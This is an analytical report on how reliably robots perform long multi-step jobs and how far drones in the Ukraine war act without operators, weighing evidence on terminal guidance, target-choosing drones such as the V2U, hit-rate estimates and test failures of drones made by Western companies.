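### Five hundred steps in a row

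Making most products takes many more steps than loading three parts, and small failure rates compound. If a job has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A job with 500 steps succeeds 0.7% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, 61% of the time at 99.9%, and about 95% of the time at 99.99%. So a robot that seems nearly perfect in a video of one step could be almost useless for a long job.

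This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that the robot can never recover from a mistake. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a humanoid that dropped a water bottle while packing a bag. The bottle landed near its other hand, so it switched to that hand to pick it up. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a newer planning model that monitors live video for spills, slips and misaligned parts.

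How much this helps depends on how many failures the robot can notice and undo. The table shows the chance of finishing all 500 steps when each attempt at a step succeeds 99% of the time.

| Failures the robot can notice and undo | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Half | 8% | 8% |
| 90% | 58% | 60% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |
| All | 95% | 100% |

Allowing more retries makes surprisingly little difference. Success depends more on whether the robot notices its mistake and can undo it. A robot can easily pick up a dropped bottle, but it can't recover spilled coffee, and a loose bolt that looks tight may go unnoticed until the machine shakes apart. Touch could be important here too, since people often detect such faults by feel.

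The table also assumes that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. If the robot failed because of a worn wrist or a confusing reflection, it will probably fail again. Retries also take time, which was already the main problem for the robots that folded boxes.

Factories can also guard against errors by testing components before assembling them. Suppose the 500 steps make ten separate components of 50 steps each. At 99% per step and with no retries, a component comes out right 61% of the time. If the factory throws away the bad ones, it needs about 1.65 attempts for each good component, compared with about 150 attempts per product if it could test only at the end. These figures leave out the steps needed to put the components together. A factory can therefore use quite unreliable robots if materials are cheap enough to waste. This method does not help with repairing the only transformer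 at a power station, because a bad mistake may leave nothing to start again with.

The cheapest way to handle a robot's failures is often to have a person fix them. If each step takes ten seconds, a 500-step job lasts 83 minutes, and a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps will need help about five times. If a person can fix each failure in a minute, one person could look after about 15 robots.

### Factories that run without anyone in them

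Some factories run unattended overnight with the lights off, which engineers call lights-out manufacturing. They are still far from self-sufficient, because the day shift has to load material, replace worn tools, clear jams and remove finished parts. Similarly, a robot that makes espresso for 13 hours, longer than a normal shift, still needs people to deliver the beans and repair its arms.

A hypothetical factory with 50 machines shows how large the difference is. Each machine runs for an average of 1,000 hours before it stops and needs a person. After an eight-hour night, 49 or 50 of them will usually still be running. If nobody came back to restart the stopped machines, about 18 would be running after six weeks and probably one or none after six months.

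Making the machines ten times as reliable would only postpone this. About 32 would still be running after six months, but fewer than ten after two years. To run indefinitely, the factory would need robots that could repair every machine, including each other, and a supply of spare parts that didn't depend on people. Claims about unattended factories are therefore hard to judge without knowing how long the factory ran, who prepared it and what people did when they returned.

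### Evidence that would change minds

Cotra would like to see a graph of how robot hands improve over time, and wonders whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If not, engineers would be missing some basic knowledge, and gaining it could take much longer.

Such a graph would be more useful if it separated hardware from software. If Google DeepMind's model went from 40% to 95% on ziplock bags with the same hand, that would support Cotra. If it improved only after someone built a hand with a much better sense of touch, Brooks and Lee would have been right about the obstacle, though that obstacle would also be on its way to being solved. Cotra said she would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics of the kind Google DeepMind works on stagnated over the next couple of years,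 but the results from 2025 and 2026 don't look like stagnation.

Lee would learn more from maintenance records. Suppose a robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, and each breakdown costs $2,000 in parts and labour. If it breaks down every 100 hours, repairs cost $20 an hour and use up most of the saving. If it breaks down every 2,000 hours, they cost $1 an hour. Companies that lease out robots will know these numbers well before anyone else. Data from Figure or its customers on the hours between failures, interventions per shift and repair costs would be more informative than another video.

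Fast growth in sales of humanoid robots is weak evidence that they are useful for work, because Denain and Rivière found that research and marketing account for most purchases. Repeat orders from a factory that had already run the robots for a year would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the factory then needed fewer people to look after them.

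## What military drones do without an operator

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a pilot often can't help a drone that gets into trouble over the front line, whereas someone can usually walk over and free a stuck factory robot. Drone makers on both sides therefore have a strong reason to hand parts of the pilot's job to software. Analysts disagree about how much of that job software now does, partly because people often call drones autonomous when they only follow pre-programmed steps, as Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* points out.

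### The stages of a mission

One of the most common drones at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera and that often destroys itself on impact. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the crew for one FPV strike at three to six people. A pilot flies the drone, an operator monitors the sensor feeds and jamming, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack.

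The table below compares each stage of a mission for an ordinary FPV drone and one with terminal guidance, which is software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. The last column covers the V2U, a Russian drone, as analysts describe its late-2025 versions.

| Stage | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | V2U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | People | People | People |
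| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with help from software | Software |
| Search | Pilot and reconnaissance crews | Pilot and reconnaissance crews | Software |
| Recognition | Pilot | Pilot, often with help from software | Software |
| Choice of target | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander | Probably software |
| Final approach | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Assessment | People | People | People, if another drone is watching |

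Software has taken over much more of the flight than of the work before and after it. Someone still has to prepare and launch every drone. A drone that explodes on impact can't show whether it hit anything, so soldiers usually check with video from a second drone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, describes Ukrainian operators watching live video together and logging destroyed vehicles on a shared digital map. Software helped them choose which video feeds to watch, but people still did most of the analysis.

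### Why jamming creates the demand

An FPV pilot needs one radio signal to carry commands to the drone and another to carry the picture back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone can't pick out the commands or the pilot loses the picture. Jammers can also drown out the weak signals from navigation satellites. Hills, buildings and distance can break the radio link too, and most drones that lose it crash or drift off course.

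Both armies have tried several ways around this. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. These drones trail a cable that nobody can jam, but the cable adds weight and shortens the flight. Russia also relays signals from one drone to the next, and it relied on this more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026.

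Ukraine has put more effort into software that runs on the drone itself. If a drone needs no radio link, jamming the link has no effect and the enemy can't trace a signal back to the crew.

### The last 500 metres

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, that reporters watched in a field outside Kyiv. An employee drove an old car along a dirt road while a pilot steered a drone towards it and selected the car on his monitor. When a red flash confirmed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew the rest of the way to the car by itself. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use this system, which takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight.

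Terminal guidance generally works by tracking a patch of the camera picture. When the pilot locks on to a target, the software stores what the target looks like. In each new picture, it looks for the patch that matches best, and it updates the stored version as the target grows larger or turns. If the target drifts left in the picture, the software steers the drone left.

Tracking software can follow a target without recognising what it is. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the guidance on the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone. The guidance follows a moving object that stands out from the background, but can't distinguish an armoured vehicle from a lorry. By April 2026, every mass-produced version of the Molniya had basic software of this kind.

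Terminal guidance covers only a small part of a flight. At 100 km/h, a drone flies the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is 5% of a six-minute flight to a target 10 km away. Those seconds matter because the drone is close to enemy jammers and low enough for buildings or trees to block its signal. The soldiers and manufacturers CSIS interviewed said that this kind of guidance software made strikes several times more likely to succeed.

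Ukrainian companies sell terminal guidance as small modules that fit many types of drone. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which draws on the 2025 CSIS report, gives a price of $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's module. The most widely used module, the VGI-9, could follow targets moving at up to 80 km/h. By October 2026, The Fourth Law's current module started at $150, according to Hindustan Times. That is still far less than the cost of a robot that can do useful work in a factory.

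It isn't clear how many drones now have such software. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon in September 2026 that no reliable count existed, but that such drones seemed to be a small percentage of the millions both sides had used. Ukraine's defence ministry said the same month that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but without a starting figure, the increase doesn't show how many drones have the software.

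### Recognising targets and finding the way

Recognition software needs much more preparation than tracking software. Developers train a neural network on pictures in which people have labelled tanks, other vehicles and guns. The network can then mark likely objects in a new picture and give each one a category and a score. CSIS found that by March 2025 Ukrainian systems could do this at an average range of 1 km in combat and 2 km in the best conditions, up from 300 metres. One of these systems, ZIR, is a module about the size of a bar of soap. Its developers trained it on publicly available data.

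*«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"), Martyshchenko's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, quotes a soldier who describes less autonomy than the title suggests. He says the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot has seen it, and mark it with a little square. The AI recognises the target in this account, but a person could still choose whether to attack it.

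Factory robots are short of training recordings, whereas the war in Ukraine produces drone footage as a by-product. Syzov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, reports that Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of this footage to a library for training military AI. Syzov also reports that experts credit recent technology, including an AI-enabled system called Hornet, with helping Ukraine hit Russian forces more accurately and further behind the front.

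Footage is of little use for training until someone labels it. Ukraine's defence ministry didn't have enough staff for this, so volunteers and companies helped. The ministry's developers kept separate pictures for testing, including some of tanks in unusual colours, behind bushes and under anti-drone nets. They found that several small models, each trained for one type of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. Small models also run on cheap chips, but developers have to retrain them when the enemy changes its camouflage. These models are much narrower than the general-purpose robot models that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind are building.

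Cameras can also replace satellite navigation. Before the flight, the crew loads pictures of the terrain, and the software matches roads, rivers and buildings in them to the camera's images. Between matches, it can use the speed of the ground across the image to estimate how far the drone has moved. Small errors in these estimates add up until the next match corrects them. Snow, fog and open water make matching difficult, and a heavily bombed town may no longer resemble the stored pictures.

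A drone that navigates by camera and uses terminal guidance for its final approach needs an operator only to find and choose the target. If recognition software does that too, the drone needs no operator after launch.

### What the V2U wreckage shows

The V2U may be the first drone in this war to work that way. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* mentions signs that Russia had used it since February 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who had inspected the wreckage, said in May 2025 that Russia was flying as many as 30 to 50 a day and training the drone's AI in the process.

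In the wreckage of V2U drones, investigators found a small Nvidia computer designed to run AI software. According to Bondar, V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 also contained modems for mobile networks, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. So nobody could have steered the later drones or approved their targets after launch.

It is harder to establish what the software did instead. A drone without a radio could fly to a point its crew entered beforehand, as many cruise missiles do. Bondar infers from the V2U's computer, reports of its software and its behavior in the air that it chooses targets. The software reportedly picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity in the camera image. A drone wouldn't need to do that to hit a fixed point, so her inference is reasonable.

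In one of her examples, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so a person might have redirected the drones.

Whether V2Us cooperate is even less certain. Six or seven sometimes fly together at different heights, with distinctive markings on their wings. If air defences shoot one down, the others reportedly scatter and then regroup. Bondar suggests they recognise each other by sight, but says this can't be confirmed.

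### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The best public evidence that a Russian drone chose its own target comes from a strike on 6 July 2026. About six small drones flew to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Hindustan Times reported the findings in detail.

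The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Two of them contained the same kind of Nvidia computer as the V2U. The Russians had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain pictures loaded for navigation and the code specifying what the drone had learned to attack. They concluded that the drone was most likely looking for propane tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the station.

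This is stronger evidence than the V2U wreckage because investigators could read the drone's instructions as well as inspect its parts. People chose the petrol station and the category of object to attack, and the software chose the particular object. McAuliffe regards this as a less comprehensive form of autonomy than the V2U's, but no one approved the final target or could call off the attack once the drones were on their way.

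### Whether fully autonomous weapons are in use

The US military's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. By this standard, autonomous weapons are decades old. Israel's Harpy, which entered service in the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself (InternetUA, *Без втручання людей*, 2026). Finding a particular kind of vehicle or fuel tank with a camera is much harder than finding a radar, which gives off a strong and distinctive signal.

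Much of the disagreement about newer drones comes from comparing statements made at different times. The CSIS report of March 2025 concluded that existing systems typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves, and that people decided whether to engage. It drew on interviews with the Ukrainian military and with manufacturers, so it contains little evidence about Russia. The Decoder repeated this conclusion about a year later, in 2026. By April 2026, Bondar had written that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

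*Defining Autonomy*, which she co-wrote a few months later, seems to contradict this. It claims that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" but also calls the V2U fully autonomous. The two claims are compatible only if "end-to-end" means more than choosing a target and hitting it. The paper does set a higher standard, in which a machine is given a goal and works out the route, target and method of attack itself. No drone in Ukraine is known to meet that standard.

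Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had attacked targets in Crimea with a drone that chose them without a radio link, but had not mass-produced the drone. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that in an earlier test near Bakhmut, roughly two years before June 2026, drones lost contact with their operators, searched an area by themselves and killed Russian soldiers. This account rests on his word, and McAuliffe notes reports that the drones were pre-programmed, in which case they may not have chosen anything themselves.

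Beskrestnov now advises Ukraine's president on defence technology. In October 2026 he said that Ukrainian forces detect dozens of Molniya-type drones a day near Zaporizhzhia that can navigate by landmarks and find targets, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Six months earlier, Bondar had described the Molniya's software as following targets that a person had selected. Beskrestnov has unusually good access to wreckage, but he works for one side in the war and did not say how many of these drones had actually chosen a target.

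Russia has therefore very probably used drones that choose their own targets by camera, and may now use them every day. These drones do much less than a soldier or even a pilot. They look for a few kinds of object in an area people have selected.

Governments have not agreed on how to respond. Ukrainian rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages, whereas Russian officials emphasise the ability to limit a weapon or switch it off. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to start negotiating a binding treaty. Any ban would be hard to enforce, because a drone that chooses its own target can look identical to one that follows a pilot's choice. Investigators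 may be able to tell them apart only by recovering the software from the wreckage.

### Uncrewed aircraft and swarms elsewhere

The US Air Force is buying much larger machines called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it ordered two competing designs into production, and it wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade at about $30 million each. In an October test, a fighter pilot gave one of the jets broad instructions in flight, and its software determined how to carry them out. The Air Force describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous.

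The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. CSIS argues that buying drones is easier than coordinating them, and that the US still lacks common software to coordinate drones from different manufacturers and services.

At a Swedish test range in January 2026, a small drone using software from the company Scaleout detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and attacked it. People had set the mission's limits and started it. They kept a radio link open throughout, with a pilot standing by, but the pilot didn't have to intervene. Quantum Systems, a German company with more than 500 reconnaissance drones in Ukraine by March 2025, was also developing recognition software, but said it wanted people to keep making the final decisions.

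Swarms would save the most labour, because one person could control many drones. In 2025, CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms in Ukraine. Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer, had promoted swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that anyone had used them in combat. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed what it said was one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified this.

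### Ground robots

A strike drone works for a few minutes and then destroys itself. Ground robots come closer to the sustained physical work of a mine or factory, because they carry out tasks such as clearing landmines and are meant to come back. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, or about 240 a day. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy also said that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, that the Russian soldiers had surrendered, and that Ukraine had no casualties.

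Ukraine uses these machines largely because it is short of soldiers. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that many front-line units have only 50 to 60% of the people they should have, and that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 km of front.

The robots still need operators. In a similar attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones cleared mines and fired on Russian positions, but people controlled the robots remotely. The Decoder cites this operation as a warning that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous". As of March 2025, Ukrainian companies had done little to put autonomous navigation into ground robots. Driving is harder to automate than flying in some respects, because a drone can fly over mud, ditches and rubble that would stop a vehicle.

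Remote control protects the soldier whom the robot replaces, but if each robot needs its own driver, an army that doubles its robots must also double its drivers. If software could do most of the driving and one person could supervise ten robots, 100 robots would need ten supervisors instead of 100 drivers. Other people would still have to load, charge and repair the robots.

The number of missions is also a poor measure of how long the robots last. Only the surviving machines returned from Lyptsi, so at least some were lost. If a robot had a 5% chance of being lost on each mission, about 1,100 robots would be lost over 22,000 missions. At 1%, 220 would be lost.

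## How reliably autonomous drones work in combat and in tests

Terminal guidance software lets a drone finish an attack after its radio link fails. According to the most widely quoted estimate, from CSIS's March 2025 report on Ukraine, this software raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) repeated the report's related claim that one or two drones could often do what used to take eight or nine.

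### Where the 70 to 80% comes from

Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers; CSIS did not test any drones. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed that the figures were correct, and people who watch attacks every day can probably estimate hit rates fairly well. But the manufacturers sell drones and guidance software, so they have a commercial interest in high figures. The report also describes no controlled comparison in which equally good pilots flew both kinds of drone against similar targets. If units kept the new modules for their best pilots, or for tanks standing in the open, some of the improvement came from those choices.

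The benefit also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators at the front told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeeded 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50% of the time. If software raises everyone's hit rate to 75%, a beginner who used to hit 10% of the time gets 7.5 times as many hits, while an expert who used to hit 40% of the time gets less than twice as many.

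CSIS calls the percentages a "target engagement success rate", but it isn't clear whether an engagement begins when the drone takes off or when it locks on to the target. Suppose that 60% of drones get close enough to lock on and that 75% of those hit. Then 45% of the drones that took off hit their targets, which is three times the ordinary rate of 15%. CSIS also writes that the software makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 15% to 45% better than a fivefold rise from 15% to 75%. The match may be a coincidence, since a rise from 20% to 70 or 80% would also be about three to four times.

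A hit doesn't necessarily destroy the target. According to CSIS, guided drones strike within a "reasonable radius", so one aimed at a tank will probably hit it, but not always where the armour is thin.

Other 80% figures are easy to confuse with this one. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites Ukrainian estimates that drones contribute to up to 80% of the Russian targets hit. That is the drones' share of all hits, and it could be just as high if nine out of ten drones missed. CSIS mentions reports that one long-range drone, the Lyutyi, accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, although people mostly steer its final approach.

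### How many drones it takes to get a hit

If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average. That is 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. Software that raised the hit rate from 15% to 75% and added $150 to the price of a $500 drone would therefore cut the average cost of a hit from about $3,300 to $870. This calculation is too simple when the drones share a problem, such as a jammer protecting the target, because the seventh ordinary drone will then probably fail for the same reason as the first six.

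The 75% figure also leaves out many failures. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43% of the team's flights hit the intended target and exploded. The table shows what happened to 100 typical flights, assuming that his categories don't overlap. The last row is 100 minus the other rows.

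| Outcome | Flights out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43 |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31 |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10 |
| Ukrainian jamming brought the drone down | about 3 |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3 |
| Dead battery, crash, missed target or other cause | about 10 |

These drones had all taken off. Jajcay found that a quarter of all drones had a fault that prevented takeoff, usually in the radio receiver or video transmitter, and crews often discovered it only while preparing to launch. When the faulty drones are included, about 32% of the drones the team unpacked would have hit and exploded.

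The next table applies the same kind of correction to the CSIS estimate. It starts from the midpoints of the estimate's two ranges and adds Jajcay's launch faults and duds. It also assumes that the 75% covers only drones that got close enough to lock on, and that jamming brings down a fifth of guided drones (an invented figure) before they get that close.

| Included in the calculation | Ordinary drone | With terminal guidance |
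|---|---|---|
| CSIS estimate | 15% (6.7 drones per hit) | 75% (1.3) |
| A quarter can't take off | 11% (8.9) | 56% (1.8) |
| Jamming on the way | already counted | 45% (2.2) |
| A fifth of those that arrive don't explode | 9% (11) | 36% (2.8) |

Guidance still makes drones about four times as effective, but the last figure is far below 75%. The true rate could be higher, because crews repair some faulty drones and use others for parts, and the people CSIS interviewed may not have counted duds as hits.

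Crews don't launch drones in bad weather, so they waste few drones but leave targets untouched. Jajcay's team had to turn down many requests because of weather, technical problems or interference. When he included those requests, the success rate fell from 43% to between 20 and 30%, so the team must have declined roughly a third to a half of all requests. If a unit with guided drones declined 40% of requests and hit the target in 75% of the rest, 45% of all requests would end in a hit on the first attempt. Better steering would not help with requests declined because of weather until the weather cleared.

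Jajcay was not selling drones, but he argues that NATO armies should not buy FPV drones, and his figures cover only one team. Mortars or bombs from other drones had already struck most of the team's targets, which may have made them easier to hit. In less than 10% of missions, an FPV drone did something no other weapon could do.

His figures neither confirm nor refute the CSIS estimate of 70 to 80%. About a fifth of the drones that reached their target failed to explode, so even perfect steering would have raised his team's success rate only to about 81%. To reach the CSIS range, guidance would have to remove almost every other cause of failure, unless the warheads were better or the interviewees counted duds as hits. There is little later evidence. Ukraine's defence ministry reported a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes for 2026, but it counted only successful ones. The Australian Army Research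 Centre warns that soldiers' accounts are authentic but partial, and that people easily generalise from success with one system.

### How autonomy fails

Guidance software can lose its target when the target moves fast, passes behind something or looks like its background. CSIS says conditions such as fog, rain, snow and darkness blind ordinary and infrared cameras, and built-up areas confuse even good software and trained operators. Radar and sound sensors can help, but they also have limits.

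Software that searches for targets by itself can also choose the wrong one. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which ten are military vehicles. Its software recognises 95% of the military vehicles but mistakes 5% of the other objects for them. It will mark nine or ten real targets and about 50 false ones, so only about one in six marked objects will be a real target. Where targets are rare, most of the objects a system marks could therefore be false targets, even if it is 95% accurate on test pictures of which half show targets. Decoys make this worse because the enemy builds them to look like targets.

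Navigation errors can prevent a drone from seeing its target. If a drone that navigates by camera misjudges its movement by 2%, it will be 200 metres off after flying 10 km without a recognisable landmark. The target may then be outside the camera's view or behind a building.

An ordinary software fault, such as a bad update, can also cause every drone running the same version to fail at once, whereas a worn motor usually stops only one.

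Even software that works well may soon stop working because the enemy adapts. For example, the X2 reconnaissance drone, made by the American company Skydio, communicated on fixed radio frequencies. Skydio had designed it to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little or no jamming. In Ukraine, Russian jammers cut its range and communications. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of the problem. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, and its next model, the X10D, can resist jamming and navigate without satellites. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, where troops use the new model mostly for reconnaissance.

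Long-range drones also lose effectiveness over time. The Ukrainian company Fire Point introduced its FP-1 attack drone in late 2024 and apparently caught Russian air defences by surprise. According to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*, the drone's effectiveness then declined steeply over a long period. It may now be recovering, but the evidence for that comes from the manufacturer.

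### Anduril's drones

Anduril, an American company founded in 2017, is one of the most prominent makers of autonomous weapons. Its Altius is a winged drone that can watch an area or carry explosives. In November 2025, a US military aircraft released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could start flying and carry out surveillance. The drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* attributes both accounts to an Air Force test summary that Reuters reported.

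In a copy of the Reuters story on LexisNexis, company spokesperson Shannon Prior called the incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said failures were a natural and intentional part of testing. She added that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no details of the results. Reuters could not find out how many Altius tests had failed. If there were 300 tests and only these two crashes, the failure rate would be under 1%, but neither the number of tests nor the total number of crashes is public.

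Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using the Altius in 2024 because Russian jamming often cut its communications and it failed to hit targets, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones struck a significant number of Russian targets, and its founder, Palmer Luckey, has claimed that Altius drones destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment. The Defense Post reports that such statements differ from what former staff, officials and drone operators said in interviews.

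Luckey's claim would require Anduril's Altius drones to have performed very well. The company has supplied Ukraine with around 100 of them, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. If they destroyed $200 million of equipment, that averages $2 million per drone delivered, including those that missed. A few hits on expensive air-defence radars could account for most of that total, so the claim could be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the SBU's decision.

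Anduril's Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter, also had trouble with Russian jamming. The company released an improved version, the Ghost X, in late 2023. A Ghost X crashed during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025, and Anduril blamed a rotor problem.

### The US Navy's drone boats

In May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Lattice, Anduril's command software, stopped during a US Navy exercise off California. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions. Sailors warned of a safety breach and a possible threat to life, according to dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing*.

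Stopping is often the safest response when an autonomous system malfunctions. RazomUA describes the boats as having entered a fail-safe mode, so in that sense a safety feature worked. But a boat that stops during an exercise can endanger nearby vessels, and a dozen boats stopping together is an example of a fault that affects a whole fleet.

According to the same Wall Street Journal report, in the summer of 2025 a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, during a ground test, and a test of the company's Anvil anti-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril published a blog post about problems with Altius, Ghost and Lattice, and DroneXL (2025) quotes it as calling such failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process". That is a reasonable defence of test failures, but it is less convincing for drones that Ukraine had already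 used in combat.

### Helsing's HX-2

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a strike drone with AI software meant to help it fly without a pilot. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders after problems in frontline tests. Bloomberg relied mainly on a German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. Kyiv Post reported that, according to the presentation, only 25% of the drones had launched in tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment.

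Militarnyi's *WELT* adds that three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult that launches the drone. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reports that the drones also lacked some of their AI components. Sources said jamming near the front repeatedly cut the link to the operators. The tests probably reveal very little about how well the full autonomous system works, because most drones never left the catapult and some lacked the software.

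Helsing rejected the criticism and said it did not know of the presentation. RBC-Ukraine quotes the company's statement to Bloomberg that the officially documented hit rate of the first flights was "encouraging". Helsing also said that Ukraine was expanding its orders after successful tests, according to Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders after successful frontline*. The German ministry said its leadership had not reviewed or approved the slides, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Reportedly Pauses Orders for Helsing HX-2 Drone*. Ukraine's ministry declined to comment. Helsing has an interest in selling the drone. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, so their interests are harder to judge.

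The German newspaper Welt later investigated the HX-2 and found a hit rate of 35.7%, according to Militarnyi. It traced most failures to the system itself rather than to Russian air defences. The video link was unstable, the drone had difficulty picking up targets, and its touch controls forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Multiplying this rate by the 25% that launched would be misleading, because the two figures come from separate reports and Helsing may have repaired or replaced the catapult in between.

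The HX-2's hit rate is well above the 10 to 15% that CSIS gives for most FPV missions, but it is about the same as a skilled pilot's and about half of what CSIS reports for guided drones. So an expensive drone with AI software may do no better than a cheap one with a good pilot, at least early in its use.

### A success against jamming

Shield AI, another American company, had better results with the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that can stay in the air for eight to ten hours. In 2024 the drone passed a flight test at a Ukrainian range while seven powerful jammers were running. Ukrainian forces then launched one about 40 km behind the front, and it flew a further 95 km into contested territory. It found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the position, and Ukrainian rockets hit the battery.

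The drone's software worked out its position from cameras and motion sensors, without satellites. Ukraine then ordered more than 200 Shield AI drones. Shield AI gave CSIS these details, and its engineers were there to help during the mission. Still, the order is better evidence than a company demonstration alone, because an army at war placed it after seeing the drone work.

### The Pentagon's drone competition

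The US Defense Department started its Drone Dominance programme in December 2025 to buy large numbers of cheap drones. It ranks companies in trials called Gauntlets and gives the best ones the biggest orders. Soldiers fly the drones in these trials, so the manufacturers can't rely on their own expert pilots.

About 100 US service members took part in the first Gauntlet, in Georgia in February and March 2026. SlashGear's *30,000 New Drones* reports that they had only two hours of training on each system before trying to hit targets 10 km away. Skycutter, a British company, won with 99.3 points, about 12 more than Neros Technologies of California, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The points are not hit rates. Only 24% of all the competitors' drones reached 10 km.

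Skycutter's drone can be controlled through a fibre-optic cable, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). A cable protects a drone from jamming even if the drone has no autonomy, so Skycutter's winning score is not necessarily evidence of better guidance software.

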